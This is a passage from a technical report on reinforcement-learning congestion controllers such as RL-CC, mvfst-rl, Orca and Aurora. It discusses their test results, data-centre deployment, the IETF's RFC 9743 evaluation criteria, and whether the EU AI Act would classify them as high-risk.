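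The team also fed the policy nine combinations of past and present conditions to learn how it decides, which is enough to illustrate its behaviour but not to verify it. RL-CC multiplies its rate by about 0.9 when congestion first appears, then by 0.94 at each further step if the congestion persists. DCQCN instead cuts harder as congestion continues.

The cluster carried traffic generated for the tests, so this was a trial, not production use. NVIDIA also lets customers load their own congestion controllers onto its BlueField-3 hardware through an interface described in *DOCA PCC*. A data-centre owner could use it to install a learned controller, but the interface's existence is not evidence that anyone runs RL-CC in production.

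### Why data centres are an easier place to start

A data centre usually has one owner, who chooses the hardware and can see all the traffic, so the owner can measure whether a new controller slows down other flows. A company on the public Internet cannot do this for other people's traffic. NVIDIA's team could also train RL-CC in a simulator that models the same network card it would run on. RL-CC's reward depends on the base RTT, which the owner can measure when the network is idle. An Internet sender has to estimate this value, and an outdated estimate probably caused Orca's and Astraea's failures in the Sussex tests.

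A network's sole owner can put a single program in charge of every sender. According to *MVFST-RL* (Sivakumar, Delalleau and colleagues, 2019), a system called Iroko does this, but the approach cannot scale to the Internet.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the Internet's technical standards, also treats data centres separately. Its 2025 guidance on new congestion controllers, *Specifying New Congestion Control Algorithms* (RFC 9743, edited by Duke and Fairhurst), notes that data-centre switches often give senders detailed signals and that the operator can limit how many kinds of controller run. A controller meant only for data centres therefore doesn't have to coexist well with every other kind. The guidance also calls for considering what would happen if such a controller's traffic crossed the Internet.

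Microsoft has a different advantage with its estimator: it can monitor the quality scores of calls and withdraw an estimator that lowers them.

### Meta's research platform

Sivakumar and colleagues at Facebook, now Meta, built mvfst-rl as a platform for training congestion controllers. They based it on the company's production software for QUIC, a newer alternative to TCP. They were mainly concerned that most research systems made the sender wait while the policy chose an action. On an emulated path from California to Mexico, with a decision every 100 ms, pausing the sender for 25 ms at each decision reduced the data sent in a minute by 1.1%, and pausing it for 50 ms reduced it by 11.4%.

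In mvfst-rl, the sender passes its measurements to the policy and keeps using the old congestion window until the policy returns an action, usually about 3 ms later. Because of this delay, the next measurements partly reflect the previous action, so the policy's inputs include a history of its recent actions. The policy can keep the window, halve it, double it, or raise or lower it by ten packets.

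The reward is log(throughput) − 0.75 × log(delay), apart from a tiny constant in each logarithm. Doubling throughput offsets a 2.5-fold increase in delay on fast and slow links alike. Aurora's fixed weights do not keep this trade-off the same across links.

Sivakumar and colleagues trained one policy on six emulated networks. On those networks, it usually had lower throughput than the highest-throughput controllers, but also lower delay. It did worse on a network it had not been trained on, which had an RTT of 20 ms and a one-packet buffer. The training networks all had RTTs of at least 54 ms and buffers of at least 14 packets.

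Meta (2019) wrote that it knew of no controller trained by reinforcement learning that had reached a production system, and that it hoped to test its own, mvfst-rl, in production. Facebook Research's *mvfst-rl* code page has been a read-only archive since 31 October 2023, which ended public development of that version. Meta may have continued the work internally, but the published evidence supports calling mvfst-rl a prototype.

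### The precedent of BBR

Duke and Fairhurst conclude from the histories of BBR and Cubic that developers do not wait for an IETF document before they deploy a controller. Google added BBR to Linux in 2016 and described it in an IETF draft only in 2018. Google's services now use it widely, as do many others. Cubic's designers published it in 2008 and Linux made it the default, but it became a proposed standard only in 2023.

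In an evaluation that Duke and Fairhurst cite, Mario Hock, Roland Bless and Martina Zitterbart found that several flows using the first version of BBR caused sustained packet loss when they shared a bottleneck whose buffer held less than about one and a half BDPs. On the example path, that is about 750 KB. Later versions of BBR fixed this problem, but BBRv3 was still unfair to Cubic in many of the Sussex tests.

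A learned controller could spread in the same way but might be harder for outsiders to examine. Google published BBR's code, whereas the Sussex group could not find public code for most learned designs. Duke and Fairhurst regret that many widely used controllers for real-time calls lack complete public specifications. A learned controller may also be harder to repair. BBR's developers could add a loss limit to its rules, but when Hè and colleagues retrained Sage to handle intermittent loss, it performed worse on ordinary traces.

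### What RFC 9743 asks of a new controller

RFC 9743 sets out what the IETF should consider before publishing a specification for a congestion controller. This includes how flows behave when they all use the new controller, how the new controller competes with existing ones, and whether it has been tested over a representative range of speeds, delays and queue sizes. The table compares some of these criteria with results for learned controllers.

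| Subject | What the guidance asks | Result for a learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme congestion | Stop sending, or slow to one packet per round trip and then wait longer between packets | Eliyahu and colleagues found a case in which Aurora kept its rate although it lost at least half its packets |
| Long queues | Try to avoid them | Sage and Astraea added little delay when all flows used the same controller |
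| Existing controllers | Check for starvation, and for more harm than standard controllers cause | Orca took close to 100 times as much bandwidth as Cubic when the buffer was small |
| Changes in the path | Evaluate their effect and cope with them | Orca and Astraea left much of the link unused after such changes |

The guidance counts added delay and packet loss as harm, much as Ware and colleagues proposed. But it sets almost no numerical limits. A controller that significantly harms standard traffic "might be suspect", and the IETF community then has to weigh that harm against the benefits.

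A controller without evidence from use across the Internet can usually get only "experimental" status. Companies should not make an experimental controller the default, and should use it only where they actively measure it and can switch it off. These are sensible conditions for a learned policy, but a company may meet them by measuring only its own flows, which would not reveal the harm to others.

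The IETF's evaluation criteria do not bind a company that does not seek IETF publication. Duke and Fairhurst describe them as matters to weigh, not strict requirements. The capitalised "MUST" in their document mostly specifies what authors and the IETF community have to cover in an evaluation. A company could run Aurora, Orca or a successor on millions of servers without any such evaluation.

Retraining is also a problem, because the guidance is written for algorithms that stay the same long enough for others to study them. A controller can become a standard on its record in use only if there is solid data that it is safe and that its design is stable. New weights can change a controller's behaviour even when its published description stays the same, so test results for the original are weak evidence about a retrained version. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, one retrained version of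 Orca left much more of the link unused than the original did.

Duke and Fairhurst also value implementations by independent teams, because they can reveal gaps in a specification. Two teams that follow the same training instructions may produce learned controllers that behave differently. Two teams' versions of Aurora behaved very differently alongside Cubic, though their training also differed. A useful specification would therefore have to include the trained weights, and a careful operator would repeat the fairness and starvation tests before releasing new weights.

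### Whether the EU's AI Act applies

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's summary of Annex III, these include systems meant to serve as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic or public utilities such as water and electricity.

Recital 55 of the European Union's AI Act, which explains the purpose of this category, describes safety components as systems that directly protect the physical integrity of infrastructure or the health and safety of people and property. A congestion controller shares out network capacity and normally doesn't protect any of these.

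In July 2026, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act. An AI system used solely for performance optimisation or service efficiency, in ways unrelated to safety, is not a safety component, but a system whose failure would endanger health and safety is. Someone could therefore argue that a controller is a safety component if its failure would block emergency calls.

The examples in *Critical Infrastructure*, part of the European Commission's draft guidance, make that argument difficult to apply to ordinary controllers. They exclude AI systems that optimise a network or predict its load, but include one that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. They also exclude a forecasting system for electricity grids, even though its errors could affect the supply, because its link to the harm is indirect. They include a traffic-light system partly because its failure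 could obstruct ambulances, so a controller that emergency services depended on would be a harder case than one that speeds up downloads.

According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), the draft also limits the category to systems used by organisations with official status as a "critical entity" under a separate EU law. The same controller could therefore be high-risk at a designated network operator but not at a company without that status.

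On this reading, an ordinary congestion controller or bitrate policy is probably not high-risk. That answer is not final, because the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission published the draft in May, before the amendments took effect. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reports that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

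The duties for systems in Annex III apply from 2 December 2027. Most systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly. If a learned controller fell under Annex III, its operator would have to decide whether retraining counts as a significant design change.

### The record of incidents

None of the studies discussed here documents an outage, or harm to other users' traffic, caused by a learned controller in service. The failures they report come from experiments, such as Orca's starvation of Cubic on emulated links and the packet losses on NVIDIA's test cards. The lack of documented harm in service is weak evidence of safety, because few learned controllers have a documented record of use and people may not recognise the harm when it occurs. If a call breaks up on a shared link, the caller cannot tell which sender filled the queue, or whether a neural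 network chose that sender's rate. Researchers identified the packet-loss problem in the first version of BBR through a planned experiment, and they were able to run the controller's code.

Network equipment could provide evidence independent of the sender. Duke and Fairhurst describe "circuit breakers", which monitor how much capacity a flow or group of flows uses and can slow or stop that traffic when they detect excessive congestion. They could stop a learned controller's worst behaviour, but a sender that takes most of a link without causing severe congestion might never trigger them.
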